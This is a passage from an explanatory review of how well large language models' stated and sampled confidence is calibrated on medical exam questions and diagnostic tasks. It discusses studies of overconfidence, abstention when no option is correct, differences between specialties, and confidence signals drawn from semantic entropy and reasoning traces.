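In the balanced vignettes, two conditions are equally likely, so confidence in either should be 50%. The model's average was between 64% and 71%. Its responses on every one of these trials also indicated that more information was needed, which was more appropriate than its stated confidence. Nazzal left these vignettes out of the accuracy figures because they have no right answer. Models may do much worse on real records. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best off-the-shelf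 model recognised diagnostic uncertainty in hospital cases from the MIMIC database with an accuracy of only 0.057. Training for that task raised accuracy to between 0.594 and 0.658.

The high AUROC is based on only seven errors by GPT-4.1-nano, all on vignettes with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline. Some were repeated errors on the same vignette with a different prompt. The AUROC could therefore change a good deal with a new set of vignettes. The same caution applies to four other models that Nazzal tried. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92 with about six errors, and GPT-5-nano had 0.64 with about 31. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC is undefined, and its average confidence of 79% left it underconfident by 21 points. The experiment supports the claim that stated confidence responds to some kinds of evidence, but it offers much weaker support for ranking the models.

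### Confidence in an answer and the probability of a disease

Doctors often need a different number from any of those above. Before ordering a test, they estimate the probability that the patient has a particular disease, known as the pre-test probability. The test result then changes it according to

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

where the odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the likelihood ratio expresses how strongly the result favours the disease. A positive result with a ratio of 5 raises a probability of 20% to 56%, and one of 90% to 98%. The first patient may need another test and the second probably needs treatment, so an error in the starting probability can change what the doctor does.

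Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3-70B, could estimate the probability that a patient had a given disease. They used the records of 660 patients at a large American hospital. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a sentence. They then either asked the model how likely the disease was or asked it a yes/no question and read the probability of "yes" from the answer token.

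Neither method distinguished patients with a disease from those without it. The average AUROC was 0.51 for the stated probability and 0.50 for the token probability, and both confidence intervals included 0.50, the value expected by chance. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method trained on the same measurements, did better on all three diseases.

The ECE values mostly reflected how common each disease was, so they would have been misleading on their own. For sepsis, the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.07 with both models, slightly better than XGBoost's 0.09. But the probabilities always lay between 0.323 and 0.337, whoever the patient was. A constant of 0.33 is fairly close to the 43% of patients who had sepsis. It is further from the 16% with arrhythmia and the 11% with heart failure, and the ECE for those diseases was between 0.18 and 0.25.

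Llama 3's stated probabilities were erratic as well. For heart failure, their ECE was 0.77, which implies an average estimate near 88% for a disease that 11% of the patients had. The ECE fell to 0.01 when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, a single extra word that should not change the estimated risk that much.

The models' internal representations contained some of the missing information. When Gao and colleagues trained XGBoost on the representations of the same sentences, for sepsis it nearly matched XGBoost trained on the raw measurements. However, the training used the patients' true diagnoses, so a hospital needs a set of reviewed charts to use this method, and it doesn't help someone who only asks a chatbot for a percentage.

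These results do not contradict the better ones on exam questions, because the two measure different probabilities. Confidence in an answer is the probability that the answer is right, whereas the probability of a disease is the same whichever answer the model gives. If the probability of heart failure is *p*, confidence should be *p* for the answer "yes" and $1-p$ for the answer "no". A model that answered "no" for all 660 patients with 89% confidence would be right 89% of the time and perfectly calibrated, but it would assign every patient the same 11% risk and miss everyone with the disease.

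A free-text diagnosis leaves out even more. If a model names pneumonia with 60% confidence, most of the other 40% may belong to bronchitis or to pulmonary embolism. A doctor may want to rule out an embolism even if its probability is only 5%, and the model's confidence in pneumonia doesn't show whether the probability of an embolism is above or below that.

Rare diseases also appear far more often in exams and published cases than on a ward, because exam writers and journal editors choose cases for their teaching value. A model that is well calibrated on such cases can still overestimate the probability of rare diseases in ordinary patients. Gao and colleagues argue that estimating pre-test probability requires knowing how common diseases are among real patients, while next-word probabilities reflect how often words follow one another in text. They tested two models that are now old, one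 of them small, using only vital signs, laboratory values and similar measurements as input. Newer models might do better, but a good calibration score on MedQA would not be evidence that they do.

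## Confidence on wrong answers and on questions with no right option

A model can be well calibrated on average and still give high confidence to many wrong answers, which are the errors most likely to mislead someone. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. The first gives every answer 90% confidence. The second gives 99% confidence on 800 questions, of which it gets 792 right, and 54% on the other 200, of which it gets 108 right. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. But all 100 of the first model's errors have 90% confidence, while 92 of the second model's errors have 54% confidence, which is low enough to make a reader check.

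To see this difference, researchers choose a cut-off for high confidence and count the errors above it. The same count gives three different rates, shown here for a cut-off of 80%.

| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors made with high confidence | 100 of 100 (100%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Error rate among high-confidence answers | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
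| Confident errors as a share of all questions | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |

The error rate among high-confidence answers matters most to someone who trusts only those answers. If *e* is the overall error rate, *s* the share of errors made with high confidence, and *h* the share of all answers given with high confidence, then

$$\text{error rate among high-confidence answers} = e \cdot \frac{s}{h}$$

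A cut-off therefore helps only if high confidence is less common among wrong answers than among all answers. If a model is highly confident about nearly everything, *s* and *h* are both close to 1 and the cut-off barely helps.

### The Chinese nurse licensure exam

*Performance of the Large Language Models* tested four systems in March 2025 on 237 multiple-choice questions from China's 2024 nurse licensure exam. Three were single models, and the fourth, Sider Fusion, is a browser extension that chooses among several commercial models. Each system had to explain why every option was right or wrong, pick one, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Ratings of 8 or more counted as high. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's published counts.

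| System | Wrong answers | Wrong with high confidence | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, high-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 35 | 33 (94%) | 14.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 67 (94%) | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 32 | 30 (94%) | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| Sider Fusion | 86 | 76 (88%) | 36.3% | 34.2% |

DeepSeek V3 gave high confidence to 232 of its 237 answers. A nursing student who ignored the other five would lower the error rate by about half a percentage point. Even if all five had been wrong, 12.9% of the rest would still have been wrong. By contrast, only 2% of GPT-4o's answers above Bentegeac and colleagues' token-probability threshold were wrong, though on a different exam.

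#### Why a significant difference can be useless

The researchers also tested whether right answers received high ratings more often than wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant for Sider Fusion (P=.01), GPT-4o (P=.03) and Gemini 2.0 Pro (P=.049), but not for DeepSeek V3 (P=.16). They took DeepSeek's result as a sign that its confidence matched its accuracy better, perhaps because of its training on Chinese medical text. This interpretation is backwards, because a useful confidence signal should differ between right and wrong answers.

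The two models' confidence ratings were almost equally weak signals of whether an answer was right. GPT-4o gave high ratings to 99.4% of its right answers and 94.4% of its wrong ones. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 98.5% and 94.3%. With ratings reduced to high or low, the AUROC is 0.525 for GPT-4o and 0.521 for DeepSeek. The difference in statistical significance depends on a few answers. GPT-4o had five low-confidence answers, four of them wrong. If one of those four had been right, GPT-4o's P value would have been about .15.

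A P value also depends on the number of questions. With ten times as many questions and the same percentages, the difference would be highly significant for all four systems, but the cut-off would still remove hardly any errors. The same applies to the few-point gaps Omar and colleagues found between confidence in right and wrong answers.

The cut-off may partly explain this, because it treats ratings of 8, 9 and 10 alike. On the Polish gastroenterology exam, answers that GPT-5 rated 8 were right far less often than those it rated 10. A stricter cut-off might therefore have caught more errors on the nursing exam too.

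#### Asking twice

Checking whether a system gave the same answer to two prompts worked much better as a filter. Each system had also answered every question with a prompt that asked only for the correct option. DeepSeek V3 chose the same option both times on 206 questions, and 14 of those answers (6.8%) were wrong. Keeping only the matching answers lowered the error rate from 30.0% to 14.5% for GPT-4o, from 13.5% to 7.4% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and from 36.3% to 25.4% for Sider Fusion.

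This filter sets aside far more answers than the confidence cut-off, 13% of DeepSeek's and 30% of GPT-4o's, so some improvement is expected. But it was also good at picking out wrong answers, which made up 47 of the 71 GPT-4o answers it set aside.

The researchers then told each system that its answer was incorrect, whether or not it was. GPT-4o changed 85 answers after the first challenge, and at least 80 of those had a rating of 8 or higher, so a high rating did not reliably predict that it would keep its answer. After three challenges, it had replaced 41 right answers with wrong ones and corrected 18 wrong ones.

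### Questions built to defeat familiar patterns

Licensing exams mostly reward recognising a typical case. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models on questions where the typical pattern is misleading. It introduced mARC-QA, a set of 100 USMLE-style questions written to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a familiar solution even when it no longer fits.

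The 100 questions use three devices. The first places a familiar cue beside a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. For example, one patient takes blood thinners, which suggests bleeding in the brain, but has a fictional syndrome and no brain. The second makes an immediate test or treatment tempting when the right choice is to seek more information. Seeking more information is an option in 53 of the questions. The third changes what counts as normal. In one question, a man who has always lived on a space station has a normal blood pressure of about 90/60. He now appears to be asleep, with a reading of 75/59 and a slow pulse. The right first step is to try to wake him, but GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure.

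The test included a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate. Five other physicians took the test and averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 (50%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (50%) and o1 (48%).

To measure confidence, the researchers ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days to make the answers vary, and calculated Brier scores from the agreement and entropy of the answers. Accuracy and Brier scores were much worse than on 254 ordinary clinical questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

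The worse Brier scores, together with the overconfidence in the reliability diagrams, show that the models kept giving the same answer to questions they often got wrong. The scores don't show that agreement had become less informative about which answers were right, because part of the difference in scores follows from the lower accuracy alone.

The researchers looked more closely at the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. They called a model confidently correct on a question if at least 11 of its 15 answers were right, and confidently incorrect if no more than four were. DeepSeek-R1 was confidently correct on 45% of these questions and confidently incorrect on 40%. "Confidently incorrect" is a loose label because it is based only on the number of right answers, not on whether the wrong ones agree. With five options, 15 wrong answers could be spread over four of them, with the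 most common one given as little as 27% of the time.

Newer models do much better on these questions. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' scores. The newer reasoning models also tended to be better calibrated, although some overconfidence remained, especially in smaller ones.

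The 2025 accuracies therefore no longer describe strong models, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the questions had been public since early 2025 and newer models may have seen them in training. The comparison with physicians is also imprecise, since the confidence interval for the five physicians runs from 55% to 75%.

### Warnings about missing information

A model's confidence might also change when it is warned that a question is incomplete. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 randomly chosen MedMCQA questions, asking each one without a warning and then with three increasingly strong warnings. The question, options and correct answer stayed the same. The mildest warning was "Some clinical details may be incomplete." The strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and told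 the model to answer cautiously if uncertain.

The models gave a confidence with each answer. A wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 counted as a confident error. Each cell below shows the result without a warning, then the result with the strongest warning. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Confident errors (% of all questions) | Share of errors made with high confidence (%) |
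|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8 → 83.6 | −1.9 → −3.8 | 3.4 → 2.8 | 20 → 17 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 80.4 | +12.5 → +9.1 | 18.0 → 13.0 | 83 → 66 |
| Llama 3-8B | 75.0 → 75.0 | +15.8 → +14.5 | 22.2 → 21.2 | 89 → 85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6 → 68.2 | +19.5 → +17.8 | 24.8 → 16.2 | 84 → 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 → 49.6 | +48.9 → +47.5 | 49.8 → 49.2 | 99 → 98 |

The table uses the gap between confidence and accuracy because some of the published ECE values can't be right. For example, GPT-4o's published ECE without a warning is 0.119, but its overall gap is 0.125, and an ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap.

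GPT-5 was much less likely than the other models to make confident errors. It made about a fifth as many as GPT-4o, although its accuracy was only four points higher. The tables don't give the total number of answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, so the error rate among these answers is unknown for most models. For Mistral-7B it must be about 50%, because almost all its answers had high confidence.

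Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models failed to take uncertainty into account, because their confidence stayed high despite the warnings. They also write in the abstract that accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but it changed little in their results. If accuracy stays the same, a calibrated model's confidence should not fall. The warnings said that information might be missing, but the researchers had removed none. Four of the five models were overconfident, which is a real problem, but they were also overconfident without any warning.

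The warnings reduced GPT-4o-mini's confident errors from 124 to 81, although its average confidence fell only from 90% to 86%. An error counts as confident if the model gives it at least 80% confidence, so a small drop in confidence can greatly reduce the count if many answers are near that cut-off. Results at several cut-offs would show how much of the improvement depends on the choice of 80%.

### When the right option is missing

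In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", placed at a random position in the list. They counted this choice as a correct abstention and any other as an error. The calibration gap is therefore average confidence minus the abstention rate.

| Model | Abstention rate (%) | Average confidence, original → option removed (%) | Calibration gap (points) | Confident errors (% of all questions) |
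|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 90.9 → 86.3 | 48.1 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8 | 90.1 → 87.1 | 50.3 | 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 80.9 → 69.1 | 49.9 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3-8B | 15.6 | 90.8 → 97.0 | 81.4 | 82.8 |

All five models abstained less than 40% of the time. GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, because its confidence fell by 12 points when the right option was missing. It ranks fourth for abstention but first for fewest confident errors. The second ranking is more relevant to someone who can see the confidence score, because a score of 60% gives them reason to doubt a wrong answer.

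The figures for Llama 3-8B are unreliable because they contradict each other. The paper reports that the model made confident errors on 82.8% of the questions but chose a wrong option on only 79.8%.

Token probability was not a consistent warning sign either. GPT-4o assigned its chosen letter an average probability of 88%, slightly higher than its stated confidence. Llama 3-8B assigned its chosen letter an average of 28%, close to the 25% expected if it could not distinguish between the four options, while its stated confidence averaged 97%.

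#### What the forced choice does

Deleting the right option doesn't remove any information from the question. If a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and vitamin C is not among the options, a model that knows the answer has four false options to choose from, including the one that says the information is insufficient. "None of these" would have been a true option, so the low abstention rates may partly reflect the wording of the abstention option.

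Exam conventions can also raise confidence in a wrong option. Normally exactly one option is right, so a model can choose by elimination. Imagine that a model gives 90% probability to the right answer, C, and 6%, 3% and 1% to A, B and D. If C disappears and the model still assumes that one of the others must be right, its probability for A becomes

$$\frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01} = 0.60$$

The model's confidence in A has risen from 6% to 60% without any new evidence for A. An abstention option should weaken the assumption that one of the listed answers is correct, but only if the model assigns abstention a meaningful probability. Open questions don't create this assumption because they have no list of options.

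Clearer instructions may make models much less likely to choose an answer when no option is correct. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) told models that there might be no valid option and that choosing an invalid one would lose them a point. On questions they had reliably solved with the right option present, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option 9.1% of the time, GPT-5 mini 12.8% and GPT-4.1 nano 45.5%. In the MedMCQA experiment, GPT-5 did so 81% of the time. The two experiments used different questions, and the MedMCQA figure also includes questions that GPT-5 could not answer in their original form. But GPT-5 got only about 17% of the originals wrong, which is too few to explain the difference.

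Newer models still answer questions that have no right option in some formats. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the right answers and told eleven models that they could answer "none". Depending on the model, they still chose an option on 12% to 97.5% of these questions. In another format, where several questions share one pool of answers, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on every benchmark but still answered 54% of the unanswerable questions in MedXpertQA-MM, a medical set with images.

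The MedMCQA experiment also lacks a control in which the abstention option appears alongside the right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model abstained because the right answer was missing or just because it was given the option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) ran this kind of control by adding "Unknown" to answerable questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it for 42.4% of problems in a logic set but only 0.6% of MedQA questions. If other models behave similarly on medical questions, most of GPT-4o's abstentions were probably a response to the missing answer.

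### From altered questions to ordinary use

The rates from altered questions don't show how often a model makes confident errors in ordinary use, because that also depends on how common such situations are. If a fraction *f* of a user's questions resemble the altered ones, the overall rate of confident errors is

$$u = f \cdot u_{\text{altered}} + (1-f) \cdot u_{\text{ordinary}}$$

GPT-4o's rate was 42.8% when the right option was missing and 18.0% on the original questions. Its overall rate would therefore be 18.2% if *f*, the share of questions with no right option, is 1%, and 20.5% if *f* is 10%. For GPT-5, the overall rates would be 3.6% and 4.9%. Neither the mARC-QA nor the MedMCQA study estimates *f*. The mARC-QA researchers say that their questions are unlikely to come up in practice and that they wrote them to find weaknesses in reasoning.

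The altered questions also differ from most consultations, in which patients rarely supply a list of options and the missing information is usually a symptom, a test result or part of the history. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, describes a test of 21 models that is closer to a consultation. All of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the possible diagnoses. These results support the concern about incomplete cases, but they describe accuracy rather than confidence, so a model that did poorly at the earlier steps might still have been suitably unsure.

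Pairs of cases are a better test of whether a model responds to evidence. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built 5,383 pairs from the synthetic patients in DDXPlus. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the key findings, so a competing diagnosis becomes correct. The main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the first case correctly repeats that diagnosis for the second. Because the model solved the first case, a repeated diagnosis is less likely to reflect a simple lack of knowledge. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% valid.

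Chen and colleagues tested 17 systems on pairs of cases in which the key findings changed from the first case to the second. Leading models were highly accurate on the original cases but often repeated the first diagnosis on the second. The pairs do not represent typical patients, because the researchers selected cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable. Their three metrics all measure accuracy, but researchers could also use the pairs to study confidence. If a model repeated its first diagnosis but reported lower confidence in it, the drop would at least alert the doctor, whereas 95% confidence on both cases would not.

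## Differences between specialties and question types

A model's calibration can vary widely between fields, which a single figure for the whole exam doesn't show. A model with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 overall might be well calibrated on skin diseases and badly overconfident on public health. Two 2026 studies looked for such differences, one using stated confidence and the other mainly using repeated answers.

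### Twenty specialties in MedMCQA

Boie and colleagues gave six commercial models 100 randomly chosen MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model rated its own answers from 0 to 100 in a second prompt. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Skin also had the highest accuracy, and social and preventive medicine the lowest. The researchers call the study the first of its kind with current models. Omar and colleagues had compared older models across five specialties a year earlier.

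The table gives the published averages over the 20 specialties and the standard deviation of each model's ECE across specialties. The last column is a rough estimate of the standard deviation that chance alone would produce with 100 questions per specialty.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean ECE | Standard deviation of ECE | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
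| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 | 0.063 | 0.035 |

Of the six models Boie and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were better calibrated than the other four, and GPT-4o was last. Boie and colleagues emphasise that accuracy and calibration ranked the models differently. Claude was third in accuracy and first in calibration, while Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy and fifth in calibration. The exact calibration ranking is less clear, because Claude led GPT-5 by only 0.003 and the same difference separated third place from fifth.

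Gemini's ECE was probably high because it rated nearly every answer at or close to 100. If it was overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or 99.8%. This would explain why its ECE was almost the same as its error rate of 9.6%.

#### Whether 100 questions are enough

The table's last column assumes that a model is overconfident in every band, so ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Any chance error in accuracy then carries over to ECE. With 100 questions and accuracy near 88%, that error is typically about three percentage points. The estimate is too high for a well-calibrated model because ECE can't fall below zero, which may explain why Claude's figure is lower than expected.

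For five of the six models, chance could account for most of the variation between specialties. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, varied much more than expected from chance.

Averaging over six models reduces the noise less than averaging over six independent samples would, because all the models answered the same questions and an unusually hard batch raises the ECE of several models at once. The typical chance error in a specialty's average ECE is therefore between 0.013, if the models' errors are unrelated, and 0.032, if they coincide completely.

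If all 20 specialties had the same true ECE, the highest and lowest measured values would still differ by about 3.7 times the typical error, or 0.05 to 0.12. The observed difference of 0.10 is within that range. That difference may well be real, particularly for GPT-4o, but the sample can't establish that skin is the best-calibrated specialty or rank the 18 specialties in between. The matching accuracy ranking adds little support, because an unlucky draw of questions both lowers accuracy and raises ECE. Small samples also inflate every ECE in the comparison.

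Bentegeac and colleagues had far more questions. On 2,487 of them, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.08 to 0.11, and with 100 questions it would be about five times as wide. MedMCQA is probably large enough for bigger samples in many specialties. About 1,000 questions in a specialty would reduce the typical error in one model's ECE to 0.01.

#### What an ECE of 0.10 implies

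Boie and colleagues claim that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in ten. This does not follow, because an underconfident model can have the same ECE.

A weaker claim is true for a model that is overconfident in every band. Its average confidence can't exceed 100%, so

$$\text{ECE} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level and has an ECE of 0.10, at least a tenth of its answers must be wrong, but it need not be highly confident in those answers. For example, a model that always states 60% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.10.

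The claim happens to be nearly right for Gemini 2.5, because its confidence was apparently close to 100% whether it was right or wrong.

### Eleven specialties and six question types

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 four-option questions. Six were general models, two were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B), and two were medically fine-tuned. Six common specialties, such as cardiology and pediatrics, had 145 questions each, originally from MedQA or MedMCQA. The other 940 questions covered five fields that medical benchmarks usually neglect, including occupational therapy and clinical laboratory science.

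Llama 3.1-70B sorted the questions into diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure or operation, and other. Its labels matched a researcher's on 94 of 100 questions.

#### How they computed semantic entropy

Testoni and Calixto compared four confidence signals: the average token probability, the probability of the whole reply, stated confidence and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy did best overall, so they used it to compare specialties and question types.

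*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) grouped free-text answers by meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if a language model classified each as implying the other. Testoni and Calixto had each model answer every question ten times. They could group the answers by the option chosen, and they applied the entropy formula to the share of answers for each option.

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. If seven answers are A, two are B and one is C, the entropy is 1.16 bits. The maximum for four options is 2 bits.

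The researchers shuffled the options before each of the ten answers, so that a model that tended to choose the first option would select different answers and have higher entropy. Otherwise, the model would have seemed sure of its answer.

AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies, but ECE requires a confidence between 0 and 1, and Testoni and Calixto do not specify how they converted entropy to confidence. A normalised score like the one in the ultrasound study would give a confidence of 0.42 in the example, although 70% of the answers agree. The choice of conversion can therefore change ECE a great deal even when the model's answers stay the same.

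#### Why the smallest model ranked its answers best

Llama 3.2-3B was the least accurate of the Llama models, answering 48% to 54% of questions correctly in the common specialties. But its semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of all ten models, significantly higher than that of second-place s1.1-32B (P=.03).

A likely reason is that small and large models make different kinds of errors. High entropy reveals errors when a model's guesses differ from run to run, but if a misconception leads the model to give the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is 0, just as it is for an answer the model reliably gets right.

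Tan and colleagues counted scattered and repeated errors on general science and trivia questions, using Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. For Llama 3.1-8B on the science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.88 when the wrong answers were scattered and 0.46 when they were repeated. These figures would give an overall AUROC of 0.84 if a tenth of a model's errors were repeated, and 0.67 if half were.

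Reasoning may have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model to the same question had a 0.65 probability of matching without reasoning and 0.77 with it. The probability rose in all ten comparisons of a model with and without reasoning. It also rose in nine of them when the analysis included only questions that the model had missed at least twice in both modes, and the tenth had too few such questions to test. None of these experiments used the medical questions, so they support the explanation without proving it.

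The small model's ranking also depends on the sampling temperature. It came first at 0.6, the temperature used for the main results, but third at 1, behind DeepSeek-R1-70B and Llama 3.1-70B. The table shows results for seven of the ten models at a temperature of 1. The last column gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
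|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 42% | 0.868 | 0.101 | 0.153 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 58% | 0.806 | 0.048 | 0.176 | 0.243 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 67% | 0.781 | 0.030 | 0.169 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 78% | 0.873 | 0.040 | 0.104 | 0.169 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 70% | 0.856 | 0.093 | 0.140 | 0.210 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 77% | 0.898 | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
| s1.1-32B | 84% | 0.852 | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.136 |

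Testoni and Calixto describe the smallest model as one of the worst calibrated, and its ECE of 0.101 at a temperature of 1 supports that description. Its high AUROC shows only that entropy ranked its answers well.

However, their main measure of calibration exaggerates the problem because it averages ECE with the Brier score, which tends to be higher for a model that is right about half the time. Llama 3.2-3B's Brier score was 37% lower than that of a constant confidence value, about the same improvement as for DeepSeek-R1-70B and slightly more than for s1.1-32B. A hospital with marked questions could correct the small model's confidence values, but the model would still answer only about half of the questions correctly.

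An earlier version of the study, *Different Questions, Different Models*, averaged AUROC with 1 − ECE and 1 − Brier score, and on that basis called the 3B model the best calibrated on treatment and definition questions. The model's high discrimination (AUROC) had raised the average and hidden its poor calibration. The published version plots discrimination and calibration separately and reaches the opposite conclusion about the model's calibration.

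#### Where accuracy and calibration diverge

In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model (89%), but Llama 3.1-70B (85%) had a better Brier score. Since higher accuracy normally lowers the Brier score, DeepSeek's confidence must have matched its answers less well. The difference was only borderline significant (P=.05), and with seven models compared in ten fields, a few such results would appear by chance. DeepSeek had the best average of ECE and Brier score in about half of the specialties.

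Definition questions were the easiest type. Most models with at least 32 billion parameters answered about 85% of them correctly, compared with 62% to 72% of questions about procedures and operations. Entropy also separated right from wrong answers less well on the harder types. Lower accuracy alone can't explain this, because AUROC, which measures that separation, does not automatically fall when a model makes more errors.

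The medically fine-tuned OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate model on procedures, at 71.5%, but had the worst calibration and discrimination there. It did well in biomedical engineering and less well in cardiology and infectious diseases. Overall, at a temperature of 1, it was less accurate than Llama 3.1-70B, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was more than twice as high.

The smaller fine-tuned model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, was more accurate than Llama 3.1-8B in all six common specialties but in only two of the five neglected fields. It also had a lower ECE and a slightly lower AUROC. Neither comparison isolates the effect of medical training, because both fine-tuned models derive from Llama 3 and the general models are from the later Llama 3.1 series.

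Testoni and Calixto also tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and report that all three models were well calibrated, but some of the published calibration figures cannot be right. On speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 31% and an AUROC of 0.50, yet the published average of its ECE and Brier score is 0.016. A perfectly calibrated model with that accuracy and AUROC would have a Brier score of 0.21, so the average would be at least 0.107.

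### Confidence from the reasoning trace

Semantic entropy requires ten answers to each question. Testoni and Calixto tried to predict correctness from a single answer instead, using the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. They counted the tokens in the reasoning, the questions the model put to itself and the occurrences of "Wait", which often introduces a second look at an earlier step. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula that keeps its weights small to avoid overfitting:

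$$\text{confidence} = b + w_1 x_{\text{tokens}} + w_2 x_{\text{questions}} + w_3 x_{\text{Wait}}$$

For DeepSeek-R1-70B, *b* was 0.83 and the weights were −0.093, −0.020 and −0.084. The features appear to be standardised, because *b* is close to the model's accuracy. If so, an answer with average counts gets a confidence of 83%. Confidence falls to about 74% if the reasoning is one standard deviation longer and the other two counts are average, and to 63% if all three counts are one standard deviation above average.

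The researchers fitted the regression on 40% of the questions, with their correct answers, and tested it on the other 60%. The table shows the results for the common specialties.

| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek | AUROC, s1.1 | ECE, DeepSeek | ECE, s1.1 | Brier, DeepSeek | Brier, s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.143 |
| Probability of the whole reply | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 | 0.116 | 0.140 |
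| Reasoning-trace regression | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.095 | 0.116 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.088 | 0.088 |

The regression has the lowest ECE for both models, but the comparison unfairly favours it. An ordinary regression of this kind sets its average prediction equal to the accuracy on the training questions, which removes any overall overconfidence. If the test questions are similar, even a regression with no features, which would predict about 83% every time, should have an ECE near zero. Semantic entropy was not adjusted using labelled answers, so a fair test would rescale it using the same 40% of the questions.

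AUROC and the Brier score better show what the reasoning trace adds. Semantic entropy did best on both, even without rescaling. For DeepSeek, the regression still discriminated much better than either probability-based signal, and it needed only a single answer. For s1.1, the regression's AUROC was no better than that of the whole reply's probability. In the neglected fields, the regression again worked well for DeepSeek but gave less consistent gains for s1.1.

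The weights don't transfer between models either. The weight for "Wait" was negative for DeepSeek but positive for s1.1 (0.071), so among s1.1 traces of equal length, those with more occurrences of "Wait" were more likely to end in a right answer. Althoubi found a similar reversal within a single model, Qwen3-8B, for which a high probability for the answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. A hospital would therefore have to refit and recheck the formula for each model it used.

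### Sets of possible answers

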